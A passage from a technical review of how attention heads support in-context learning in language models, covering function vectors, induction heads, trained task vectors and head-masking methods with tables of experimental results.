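| Capitalize | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
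| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The sum beat the extracted vector in seven of eight tasks, and beat a prompt with ten examples in three. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works when selecting a word and transforming it rely on separate mechanisms. But several sums still scored poorly, and the pattern did not hold across models. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the sum for capitals scored 37% and the extracted vector 73%, while in the 70-billion-parameter version both exceeded 90%.

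### Function-vector heads and induction heads

An older explanation of in-context learning is based on induction heads. When a token appears again, an induction head attends to what followed it the first time and makes the same continuation more likely. In a text that has already mentioned Marie Curie, such a head helps to complete the next "Marie" with "Curie". This copying can't produce "slow" from "fast" if "slow" appears nowhere earlier in the prompt. But on prompts with examples, induction heads and function-vector heads both tend to attend to the examples' answers. In GPT-J, three of Todd and colleagues' ten function-vector heads also behave as induction heads on random text.

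Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, distinguished function-vector heads from induction heads in 12 models with between 70 million and seven billion parameters. Each head's function-vector score was its average indirect effect. To get its induction score, they repeated a random sequence of 50 tokens and measured how strongly the head attended to the token that an induction head should copy. In seven models, the top 2% of heads on one score did not overlap with the top 2% on the other, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. Function-vector heads still typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so the two scores were related.

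This correlation complicates ablation experiments. Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads by replacing each head's output with its average over many prompts, which removes whatever was specific to the current prompt. They measured accuracy with ten examples on 19 tasks not used to score the heads. Ablating either induction heads or function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads, and function-vector heads mattered more. But when they spared the top function-vector heads, ablating induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as ablating random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop. The difference between the two types grew with model size, and in the smallest model they had similar effects.

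*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2025) had also used ablations but reached the opposite conclusion. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to heads that have both high induction scores and high function-vector scores. They also point out that some earlier work instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models they tested.

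How much induction heads contribute also seems to depend on how a model is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison in a standard model, a model that gained layers during training, and one that reuses its layers in a loop. In all three, function-vector heads again mattered more than induction heads for learning from examples. But ablating larger numbers of induction heads, while sparing function-vector heads, reduced performance more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one.

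Induction heads may develop into function-vector heads during training. In the Pythia models, a family with public checkpoints from throughout training, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which then declined, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, but they did not test this by suppressing induction heads during training.

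### Recognizing a task and learning its rule

Average indirect effect measures how much a head helps, but not what it contributes. For instance, examples of sentiment classification show both that the answer should be "positive" or "negative" and which label fits a given review. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) call identifying the possible labels task recognition and choosing the right one task learning, and they find that different heads support each.

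The model scores each token in its vocabulary by multiplying that token's vector by the final residual stream. Their method uses these vectors to give each head two scores. A head's recognition score is the length of the part of its output that lies in the space spanned by the labels' vectors. Its learning score is how much more the output raises the right label's score than the wrong ones', divided by the recognition score. Suppose the vectors for "positive" and "negative" are (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), and "positive" is right. A head that writes (3,3,0) has a recognition score of about 4.2 and a learning score of zero, because it raises both labels' scores equally. A head that writes (1,−1,0) has a recognition score of only about 1.4, but its learning score is also about 1.4, the maximum in this example.

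Yang and colleagues tested the distinction on seven classification datasets, mainly with Llama3-8B. Ablating the top 3% of recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, which capped accuracy at the same level. Ablating the top 3% of learning heads cut accuracy by about 30% but reduced the share of valid labels by only about 10%. When they scrambled the letters of the example texts, leaving only the labels to learn, ablating learning heads made almost no difference. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols such as 0 and 1, ablating the original recognition heads had little effect.

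Recognition heads attend more to the labels in the examples and are largely the same across tasks, whereas learning heads attend to the query text and vary more. Induction heads overlap considerably with recognition heads, and ablating either kind does similar damage. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Yin and Steinhardt, who did not ablate heads that belonged to both of their groups. The tasks also differ, since the right label in classification usually appears in the examples, where a head can copy it, while the answer to an antonym prompt is usually new.

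Yang and colleagues then built task vectors from each type of head and added them to prompts without examples. Vectors from recognition heads raised classification accuracy to the level the model reaches with examples, and vectors from learning heads helped less. A vector may therefore improve classification mostly by steering the model toward the set of possible answers. When the task was to write a positive or negative film review, which has no fixed set of answers, a language model acting as judge gave the highest ratings to reviews produced with vectors from learning heads.

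### Selecting heads by their departure from average behaviour

Finding function-vector heads by their causal effect is slow, because every head needs a separate run on every shuffled prompt. In September 2026, Adler and colleagues proposed a faster method based on what they call a mean field. From ordinary web text they estimate what a head would write at a given token if it simply followed its usual habits, attending to each type of token as much as it does on average and taking from it what it takes on average. On a prompt with examples, they compare this with the head's actual output at the final colon, where the answer should follow:

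r = (average output at the colon on the task's prompts) − (mean-field output at a colon)

They add up the r vectors of the ten heads with the longest r to make the function vector. Apart from collecting the web statistics once for each model, this takes one ordinary run per prompt and no shuffled examples.

The method changes both the choice of heads and the vectors, so Adler and colleagues tried every combination of the two. The table shows accuracy in Gemma-2-2B on 120 test questions per task. "Plain" means the ordinary averages that Todd and colleagues use.

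| Task | Causal heads, plain | Causal heads, r | Mean-field heads, plain | Mean-field heads, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Capital | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Country's language | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Country's currency | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| French translation | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |
| Average | 38% | 58% | 42% | 39% |

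On average, the full mean-field method performs as well as the original (39% against 38%), but it fails completely on capitals and currencies. The best combination keeps the causal heads and uses r as the vector, which suggests that subtracting a head's usual output is the more dependable of the two innovations. In GPT-J, however, all four combinations practically tied on the three tasks tested.

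The failures may occur because the length of r measures how unusual a head's output is, not whether it helps. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that heads sensitive to the examples' labels include both "writers", which promote the answer, and "cancellers", which work against it. Causal selection ranks heads by how much they raise the probability of the right answer, so it should mostly leave cancellers out.

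The two methods each picked ten heads in Gemma, but only two or three were the same, and the mean-field heads were in earlier layers. Either set could still make the model produce antonyms and past tenses. A working function vector therefore shows that its heads carry usable information about the task, but other heads may carry it too.

Accuracy also depends on how the vector is added. In Gemma, adding each head's vector at the head's own layer raised accuracy by about 13 points on average compared with adding their sum at one layer. When Adler and colleagues used this approach in GPT-J, at double strength, with plain averages from Todd and colleagues' ten heads, the model answered every past-tense question correctly. In Todd and colleagues' original experiments, accuracy with the past-tense vector was 19.7%. The two groups used different word lists, but a low score may reflect how the vector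 was added as well as what it contains.

### Calling up what the model can already do

Function vectors are strong evidence that editing activations can elicit an ability. Todd and colleagues' procedure assumes the model already has that ability. They choose heads using only tasks on which examples help the model, average the heads' activations over prompts it completes correctly, and test mainly on questions it can answer when given examples. GPT-J's weights already encode that "bad" is the opposite of "good", and the vector gets later layers to use that knowledge.

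A summed vector can, however, exceed the model's accuracy with examples. The vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list scored 60% in GPT-J, compared with 32% for ten examples. GPT-J can name capitals and can pick out the last item in a list, so the vector probably combined two existing abilities that the examples had not brought together.

The case for elicitation is weaker when the vector is trained. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) applied the method to two models that process images and text. The models had to name the object in a given relation to another, such as above it or to its left. One of them, OpenFlamingo, got only 9.7% right on artificial images even with four examples. Fu and colleagues extracted function vectors, then fine-tuned them on a modest amount of data while keeping the model's weights frozen.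 The trained vectors clearly outperformed examples in the prompt. Part of the improvement may still be elicitation, but a trained vector can also contain information from its training data that the model never had.

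## How well function vectors hold up across models and prompts

A technique meant to replace fine-tuning has to work in whichever model someone wants to adapt. Todd and colleagues reported function vectors in GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Llama 2. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested them in 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. With settings close to the original ones, in fewer than half of the cases did the vectors recover at least half of the benefit of giving examples in the prompt.

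### A test on 36 models

The 11 tasks all ask for a word: the opposite of a word, the past tense of a verb, the capital of a country, or a translation between English and French, Spanish, German or Italian, in either direction. Da Silva and colleagues measured how much of the model's ability with five examples a vector restores when the prompt contains none:

recovery = (best accuracy with the vector) / (accuracy with five examples)

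If a model gets 40 of 50 questions right with five examples and 30 with the vector, recovery is 75%. "Best" means the highest accuracy across all the settings tested. The default settings cover every layer but only two numbers of heads (2 and 16, or 2 and 64 in the largest models), and add the vector without scaling it. The full search covers every layer, eight numbers of heads from 2 to 1,024, and eight multipliers for the vector from 0.5 to 64, which makes 2,048 combinations for a model with 32 layers.

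They also tested task vectors, a simpler method that Hendel, Geva and Globerson introduced in 2023. This method copies the whole residual stream at one layer from the last token of a prompt with examples, then writes it over the same layer and position in a prompt without examples. It doesn't select heads, so the only setting is the layer. The table gives the share of model-task combinations that reached each level of recovery.

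| Method | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The jump from 20% to 52% suggests that many of the default failures came from poor settings, and that the heads did carry usable information about the task. But a quarter of the combinations stayed below half recovery even after the search. Building the vector took about 40 minutes for each task in each of the smaller models, and finding good settings took another 90 minutes.

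Task vectors did better at every level than function vectors with default settings, which is the fairer comparison. They did worse only against function vectors found with the full search. Task vectors also worked reasonably well in all seven of the tested models with 13 billion or more parameters.

The recovery measure can overstate success for two reasons. It doesn't subtract the accuracy a model has with neither vector nor examples, so a model that can already do part of a task starts with some recovery. The researchers also chose the best settings on the same questions they used for the final score, which especially favours the full search. They used only 50 test pairs per task for function vectors because they were looking for large differences. With 50 pairs, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of nearly six percentage points, so a single combination could easily be placed above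 or below a threshold by mistake, though the overall pattern is unlikely to change.

Da Silva and colleagues could not explain why some models respond and others don't. They compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, types of attention, vocabulary sizes and other features, and found no pattern. Function vectors worked better on average in models that were trained further after pretraining, for example to follow instructions, while task vectors worked about the same or worse in those models. The researchers lacked the resources for controlled experiments and acknowledge leaving out newer models and many possible settings.

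### How many heads a function vector needs

Todd and colleagues' method assumes that a small group of heads carries most of the task information. GPT-J fits this assumption well. On country capitals, Da Silva and colleagues found that a vector built from only two of its 448 heads nearly matched the best result they could get.

In Mistral-7B-v0.3, by contrast, the vector had little effect on the same task until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. On average across models, translation from English also worked better with 64 or 128 heads than with 32 or fewer. Translation into English and the other tasks usually worked best with a small number of heads. The heads with large causal effects were mostly the same across tasks in GPT-J but differed from task to task in Llama-3.1-8B.

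These results are evidence against the idea that every model handles such tasks with a handful of heads, but weaker evidence that Mistral needs hundreds. The method ranks each head by its individual effect, and if several heads do the same job, replacing one may change little. A useful head could then rank low and enter the vector only when the list is long, along with many heads that contribute nothing. Removing heads from the working vector one at a time would show how many it needs. Adding the sum at a single layer may also be part of the difficulty, since Adler and colleagues got better results by adding each head's vector at that head's own layer.

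### New wordings and new formats

Users word the same request in many ways, so a vector should also work when the prompt is worded differently. Nadaf (2026) tested this in *Steerable but Not Decodable* on 12 tasks, with eight wordings of each, in six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. For the task of giving opposites, the wordings included "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". Nadaf extracted a vector using one wording and applied it to prompts that used another, for all 4,032 ordered pairs across the tasks and models.

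Changing the wording made little difference on tasks where the vectors worked at all. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on opposites, plurals and past tenses fell by less than ten percentage points. The largest drop was about 18 points, for translation into Spanish. However, each of these vectors was the average residual stream on prompts with examples minus the average on prompts without them, rather than a sum of head outputs.

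The wordings also named the task, so the model had some idea of what to do even without a vector. Adding the vectors still raised average accuracy by 25 to 41 points, depending on the model. Accuracy with a vector tended to be highest where the model was already fairly good without one, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87. For example, accuracy with the vector at naming a word's category was 90% in the base Gemma model and 9% in the base Llama model. Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect existing abilities and don't add new ones. The correlation fits that view, but some of it is automatic, because accuracy with a vector includes questions the model would have answered correctly anyway.

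Function vectors hold up much less well when the format of a question changes than when its wording does. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared three formats: open-ended English questions answered with a word, open-ended questions in another language, and English multiple-choice questions answered with a letter. They tested four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families on seven relations, such as opposites and cause and effect. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles to each other when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. In Llama-3.1-70B, vectors for different relations in the same type of question were far more alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).

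Vectors that point in different directions may still have similar effects. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that different types of prompt produced vectors for steering a model's behaviour that had distinct directions but similar performance. Opiełka and colleagues therefore also tested their vectors' effects.

They first looked for heads that represent a relation in the same way across prompt formats. For each head, they compared its outputs on every pair of 1,050 prompts. A head scored high if its outputs were similar for prompts with the same relation and dissimilar for prompts with different relations, regardless of format. They call the sum of the top heads' outputs a concept vector. The table shows how many heads ranked among the highest on both this score and the causal score used for function vectors.

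| Model | Top 5 of each | Top 20 of each | Top 100 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The two groups share few of their top-ranked heads, but they are not unrelated. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two sets of 100 heads have 28 in common, while two random sets of that size would share about ten.

To compare the vectors, Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two of English-to-French translation. When such a prompt mixed opposites with translation and ended with "salty", Llama-3.1-70B gave a 49% probability to the start of the French word "salé" and 2% to "sweet". They then added vectors for opposites that they had extracted from each format. The table shows which tokens gained most, in percentage points.

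| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice in English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". So the function vector from French questions led the model to an opposite in the wrong language, and the one from multiple-choice questions led it to the bracket that comes before an answer letter. The concept vector favoured "sweet" in all three cases. Anyone using a function vector should therefore extract it from prompts in the format where it will be used.

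Concept vectors did almost nothing on prompts without examples, so they can't readily replace function vectors. They can only strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests. The researchers also copied single heads' outputs between prompt formats to see whether concept heads would then have an effect. In Llama-3.1-70B, the five heads with the largest effects included between one and four of the top function-vector heads but none of the top five concept heads. This test is not very informative for multiple-choice prompts, where copying a head's output from another format had an effect of at most 0.02.

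Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations. Concept heads may detect the relation, which function-vector heads then act on, or they may belong to a backup mechanism that the model rarely needs. Their selection also favoured heads that encode all seven relations, so it may have missed heads that encode only one.

### When transferable task information appears

A model's information about the task differs between heads and also changes as the model reads a prompt. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) followed task vectors through prompts made of pairs such as "Q: true A: false". They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and got similar results with Qwen3.

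Task vectors taken from the colon after "A", just before the answer, worked well and improved as the prompt included more examples. The researchers also copied the residual stream from each of four other tokens (the "Q", the colon after it, the "A" and the line break before the "A") to the same kind of token in a prompt without examples. These vectors gave accuracy close to zero on most tasks. Yet once the model had read one complete example, simple classifiers could tell from any of these tokens which of 14 tasks the prompt contained, almost without error. Information about the task is therefore present throughout the prompt, but copying it to another prompt seldom makes the model perform the task unless it comes from just before an answer.

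The contrast is only partial. Moving the state at the colon after "Q" to the colon after "A" restored part of the model's performance, so some information at other tokens is evidently usable when moved to the right position.

Task vectors did poorly on two of the 14 tasks, even at the best token. Both tasks involved counting how many of three words were colours or fruits. All three Gemma models improved considerably when given examples, but task vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy the models reached with 32 examples. Function vectors, which are added to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, also did poorly. Li and colleagues suggest that counting depends on intermediate results spread over several tokens or layers, which one vector at one token cannot reproduce.

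Longer answers caused further problems. Task vectors could support some tasks that repeat one operation, such as giving the opposites of three words, but when each word required a different operation, the vector usually produced only the first part of the answer. The states at the commas between answers contained information about the later parts, but copying those states did not fully restore the ability. Such tasks might require renewing the edit as the model writes. These limits are easy to miss because, as *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) points out, most research has used tasks that are easy to infer from examples and have one-token answers.

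### Whether extraction is to blame

All these failures involve vectors that researchers took from a model's activations. A better vector might exist even where averaging or copying doesn't find it. To test this, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained the vector directly in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*. They kept the model's weights frozen, added a vector θ to the residual stream, and adjusted θ by gradient descent to make the right answers more likely:

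loss = −log p(right answer | question, θ)

For opposites, they trained on 240 word pairs, used another 160 to decide when to stop training, and tested on 400 more. Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, so a single vector has 4,096 trainable numbers. The table gives the model's average accuracy on seven tasks: three from Todd and colleagues' collection and four in text classification. The first five rows use prompts without examples.

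| Where the vector was added | Function vector | Task vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 37.3% | 37.8% | 83.5% |
| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 78.4% |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 31.9% | 18.0% | 86.4% |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 6.1% | 19.2% | 82.4% |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 0.4% | 18.2% | 51.4% |
| Last token, layer 16, with eight examples | 74.8% | 56.1% | 84.6% |

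With eight examples and no vector, the model scored slightly under 80%, which is lower than its score with one trained vector. The fifth row shows that using more vectors can lower the score. The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting on the three simplest tasks.

The function vectors could probably have done better than 37.3%. Yang and colleagues always built them from 100 heads, and the tests on 36 models showed how much the number of heads and the strength can matter. But poor settings are unlikely to explain a gap of 46 points. Trained vectors also beat extracted ones at every layer, and they roughly matched examples in larger models such as Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-34B.

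In classifying the sentiment of film reviews, a trained vector scored 92.9% and LoRA scored 91.6%, a difference of 11 answers on a test set of 872. This version of LoRA was very restricted, with a rank-1 correction to one matrix in the first layer, so the result doesn't show that a vector can match LoRA as people normally use it.

*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) shows that task vectors work better the more closely the model's predictions match those it makes with examples. Its method runs the model on unlabelled questions, with and without examples, and fits a matrix W without gradient descent. Given the hidden state h without examples, W predicts how the examples would change it. For a new question, the method replaces h with h + Wh, so the addition depends on the question, unlike a function vector. Across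 eight classification datasets and five models, average accuracy was 9.2% higher than with earlier task-vector methods. However, W is much larger than a function vector, with about 16.8 million entries in a model of width 4,096, and the method applies it to the output of the last layer, after most of the model's computation is done.

A single trained vector can replace the examples in a prompt, at least in the eight models that Yang and colleagues tried, despite the objection that a single vector can't do this in many models. This result is also compatible with the vector eliciting knowledge the model already has. The same vector goes into every prompt, so it cannot contain the opposites of 400 words that were not in its training data, and the model must supply them.

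But the result doesn't restore the claim that a few heads supply the task information, because training doesn't depend on where a vector comes from. Heads seem to matter more for using the vector. Yang and colleagues zeroed the 10% of later heads that were most important for the right answer when the vector was in place, and accuracy fell far more than when they zeroed a random 10%.

It also doesn't solve the problem of format, since they trained each vector for the same kind of prompt they tested it on. Their vectors didn't carry over well between tasks either. A vector trained on SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, scored at most 1.3% on five of the other six tasks. It scored 46% on the sixth, RTE, which asks a similar question and has the same answers, "true" and "false". Random guessing between those answers would be right about half the time, so the vector may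 have led the model to use the right two words without helping it choose between them.

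## Switching heads off to select a task

A mask switches heads off rather than adding a trained vector to the model's state. In *Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction*, Han, Zeng and colleagues (2025) train a separate mask for each task, which sets every head in the model to on or off. With the chosen heads off, the model performs the task even though the prompt contains only the input and no instruction. Pruning studies showed in 2019 that transformers can lose many of their heads with little effect on accuracy, but Han and colleagues remove heads to select which task the model performs.

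### Training a yes-or-no mask

A model with 1,024 heads has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible masks, far too many to try. Gradient descent can't search them directly either, because it works by small adjustments and a switch has no setting between 0 and 1. Han and colleagues use a workaround, for which *AHAMask* gives the formulas. Each head gets an ordinary number M, which training can adjust. At every step, M determines the head's switch m:

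S = σ((M + G) / τ)

m = 1 if S ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. G is fresh random noise at each step, so that training tries different combinations of heads, and τ is a setting called the temperature. The model runs with the hard switches m, but the update to M treats each switch as if it were the smooth value S:

∂L/∂M ≈ (∂L/∂m) · S(1 − S) / τ

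The factor ∂L/∂m is the rate at which the error changes as the head's output grows. If increasing the head's output increases the error, M falls and the head is off more often. After training, the researchers drop the noise and keep the heads whose M is zero or higher.

Every M starts near 4, so almost all heads are on at first. The temperature τ controls how easily training can switch them off. With M = 4 and τ = 4, and ignoring the noise, S is 0.73 and the factor S(1 − S)/τ is about 0.05. When τ reaches 0.5, its final value in *AHAMask*, the factor for the same M is about 0.0007. Late in training, then, only heads close to the boundary between on and off still change much.

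### Masks compared with instructions

Han and colleagues' code covers five model families (Llama, Phi, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma), translation among seven languages, and 35 short tasks such as giving antonyms or naming a country's currency. A blogger writing in Chinese re-ran part of it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *【论文复现】Heads Up*. The training data were 9,900 sentence pairs for each direction of translation between English and Chinese, and 2,298 word pairs for antonyms, with each pair made up of an input and the right answer. The mask for translation into Chinese kept about 824 of the model's 1,024 heads on, the one for antonyms kept 832, and the one for translation into English kept 934.

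The table gives results on 100 held-out examples per task. The translation score, ROUGE-L, measures overlap with a reference translation and has a maximum of 1.

| Condition | Antonyms | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither instruction nor mask | 12% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Instruction only | 30% | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Mask only | 76% | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Both | 63% | 0.60 | 0.65 |

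For translation, the mask works about as well as the instruction. Given "I have never seen such a beautiful sunset", the unmasked model chatted about sunsets, while the masked model translated the sentence into Chinese. When the blogger shuffled the mask, turning off the same number of heads at random, the model went back to chatting. Without an instruction, the trained mask lowered the average error per token in translating into Chinese from 2.64 to 0.99, while the shuffled mask raised it to 3.07.

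The large gain on antonyms is less convincing. The test cut off each answer after ten tokens and checked whether it contained one particular antonym. The unmasked model took about three times as long as the masked one, which suggests that it was writing whole sentences and sometimes reached the limit before giving the antonym. Part of the mask's effect may have been to make the model answer with one word.

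Han and colleagues conclude that models contain "functional pathways", groups of interdependent heads that particular tasks rely on, and report that switching off heads outside a pathway can improve performance. The results with shuffled masks partly support this conclusion, because they show that it matters which heads stay on. The task may not need all 824 of the heads that stayed on, though. Every head started on, and the re-run did not penalize active heads, so nothing in training favored switching off a head that made no difference.

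The re-run also measured where the heads attended when the model had to pick the verb, or the adjective, from a list of three words. In the verb task, the heads left on gave the right word 43% of the attention they gave to the list, compared with 38% for the heads that the mask switched off. In the adjective task, the figures were 46% and 48%. The mask evidently does not just separate heads that attend to the answer from heads that don't.

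### The same method on audio models

The audio models in *AHAMask* are SALMONN, with 1,600 heads in its language model, and two versions of Qwen2Audio, with 1,024 each. Such models are particularly sensitive to how instructions are worded. Putting SALMONN's transcription instruction in capital letters raised its word error rate from about 2% to 12%. Adding "Male or Female" to the instruction for recognizing a speaker's gender made the model answer "Male" almost every time. Longer and more complex wordings usually lowered performance too.

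A mask selects the task without a worded instruction. The table compares masking with giving one clear instruction per task, for SALMONN and for the base version of Qwen2Audio, which was not trained to follow instructions.

| Task | SALMONN: instruction → mask | Heads on (of 1,600) | Qwen2Audio-Base: instruction → mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription (word error, lower is better) | 2.1% → 2.1% | 1,525 | 1.8% → 3.1% |
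| Speaker's gender (accuracy) | 96.8% → 98.1% | 1,259 | 72.4% → 89.2% |
| Emotion (accuracy) | 69.7% → 70.0% | 1,146 | 56.3% → 57.1% |
| Same speaker or not (accuracy) | 93.5% → 93.2% | 1,311 | 49.2% → 85.8% |
| Translation into Chinese (BLEU, higher is better) | 34.5 → 33.9 | 1,551 | 45.0 → 39.3 |

In SALMONN, masks and instructions performed about equally well. The base model gained most from masks on tasks that its pretraining had barely covered. On transcription and translation, its two pretraining tasks, it did worse with a mask. Random masks with the same number of active heads scored about zero on every classification task. Masks also failed to transfer between the two versions of Qwen2Audio, even though one is a fine-tuned copy of the other. Each version had zero accuracy on the gender task when it used the other's mask. Prakash and colleagues had found that the heads responsible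 for entity tracking kept their roles after fine-tuning, so a mask seems to depend on finer details of a model than which heads do which job.

The differences are larger when a model must do two things at once and combine the answers in a set format. In the next table, gender accuracy counts only answers in the right format.

| Model and required output | Right format: instruction → mask | Gender correct: instruction → mask |
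|---|---|---|
| SALMONN, gender then transcript | 98.6% → 99.1% | 68.0% → 97.8% |
| SALMONN, transcript then gender | 16.0% → 97.6% | 46.0% → 97.8% |
| SALMONN, both in JSON (a data format) | 69.2% → 98.9% | 51.1% → 97.3% |
| Qwen2Audio-Instruct, both in JSON | 0% → 58.5% | none → 89.2% |
| Qwen2Audio-Base, transcript then gender | 10.9% → 33.9% | 4.2% → 58.8% |

These comparisons favour the masks, because each mask was trained on 28,539 recordings with answers in exactly the required format. They show that a trained mask is more dependable than a written instruction, but showing that masking is a good way to train would require a comparison with LoRA on the same recordings.

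One clip shows how a mask selects a task. A woman cries "I know, I know", and the correct emotion is "sad". The researchers switched heads on in order of their M values from the emotion mask. With fewer than 848 heads on, SALMONN produced nothing meaningful. As more were switched on, it answered "Happy", then "Neutral", and from 873 heads, "Sad". Beyond 1,429 heads it wrote "Someone is crying" instead of naming an emotion, and with nearly all heads on it transcribed the words. In this example, at least, the last 170 or so heads don't help the model recognize sadness, and the mask works partly by switching off heads that lead it to a different task.

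### Several masks for the same task

The researchers also added a small penalty for each active head. SALMONN then recognized gender with the same 98% accuracy using 299 heads instead of 1,259. Transcription became noticeably worse when the penalty reduced the number of active heads to 581. So most of the heads in an unpenalized mask may be unnecessary, at least for simple tasks.

The researchers trained the gender mask three times with the penalty on, using different random seeds. The masks kept 299, 319 and 300 heads and were about equally accurate, but the later two each differed from the first at roughly a hundred heads. The researchers call this an "all roads lead to Rome" effect. However, the masks with 299 and 319 heads share about 261, compared with 60 expected by chance, and the 230 heads common to all three still reach 98% accuracy. This looks more like one core group with interchangeable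 additions than like separate pathways.

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) study how stable a head's role is. They multiply each head's output by a gate, which can take any value from 0 to 1, and train the gates to make correct answers more likely while keeping the model's weights fixed. A gate near 1 is ambiguous because the head may be useful or make no difference. They therefore continue training twice from the same starting point, once with a slight pressure to keep heads (giving gates G⁺) and once with a slight pressure to drop them (G⁻).

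| Role of the head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | near 1 | near 1 | G⁻ |
| Harmful | near 0 | near 0 | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | near 1 | near 0 | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

For example, a head with G⁺ = 0.97 and G⁻ = 0.04 scores 0.04 as helpful, 0.03 as harmful and 0.93 as irrelevant. Nam and colleagues tested four Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters. On average, about a quarter of heads scored at least 0.5 as helpful for questions on syntax and common sense, and just over half did for maths. As the scores predicted, switching off helpful heads made correct answers less likely, switching off harmful ones made them more likely, and switching off irrelevant ones changed little.

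However, the same head often got different roles across ten runs with different random seeds. The table shows the share of heads in Llama-3.1-8B that scored at least 0.5.

| Task | Helpful in all ten runs | Helpful in at least one | Harmful in all ten runs | Harmful in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 59.2% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% | 0.6% | 22.2% |
| Maths | 25.3% | 75.0% | 1.0% | 21.2% |

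One reason is redundancy. If heads A and B supply the same information, the model can lose either but not both, so whichever head a run drops, the other will appear helpful. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping groups of heads, each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Noise in the fitting probably adds to the variation, and they suggest fitting the gates more than once. In either case, "harmful" describes a head within one configuration and is hardly ever a fixed property of the head.

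In another experiment, they trained gates to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fail at tasks when the prompt showed ten worked examples but succeed when it contained an instruction and a single example. They trained the gates on five of Todd and colleagues' tasks and tested them on a sixth, with each of the six held out in turn. Accuracy from the ten examples always fell to zero, while accuracy with the instruction was mostly preserved on three of the six tasks. Gates trained for the opposite effect preserved accuracy from examples on four tasks. When forming plurals, for example, these gates lowered accuracy from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to zero with an instruction. The heads that work out a task from examples are therefore at least partly distinct from those that follow instructions, although the uneven results suggest that some tasks use heads from both groups.

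### Heads that a task cannot do without

A mask that works shows that the heads left on are sufficient, together with the feed-forward layers. To find out which heads are necessary, one has to remove them and see what fails. Testing every head separately is slow. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, switch off many random heads at a time and work out afterwards which ones mattered. If removing a certain head costs 20 points of accuracy, every test without that head should score about 20 points lower, whatever else is missing. They write the results as a system of equations:

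y = b + Φx + ε

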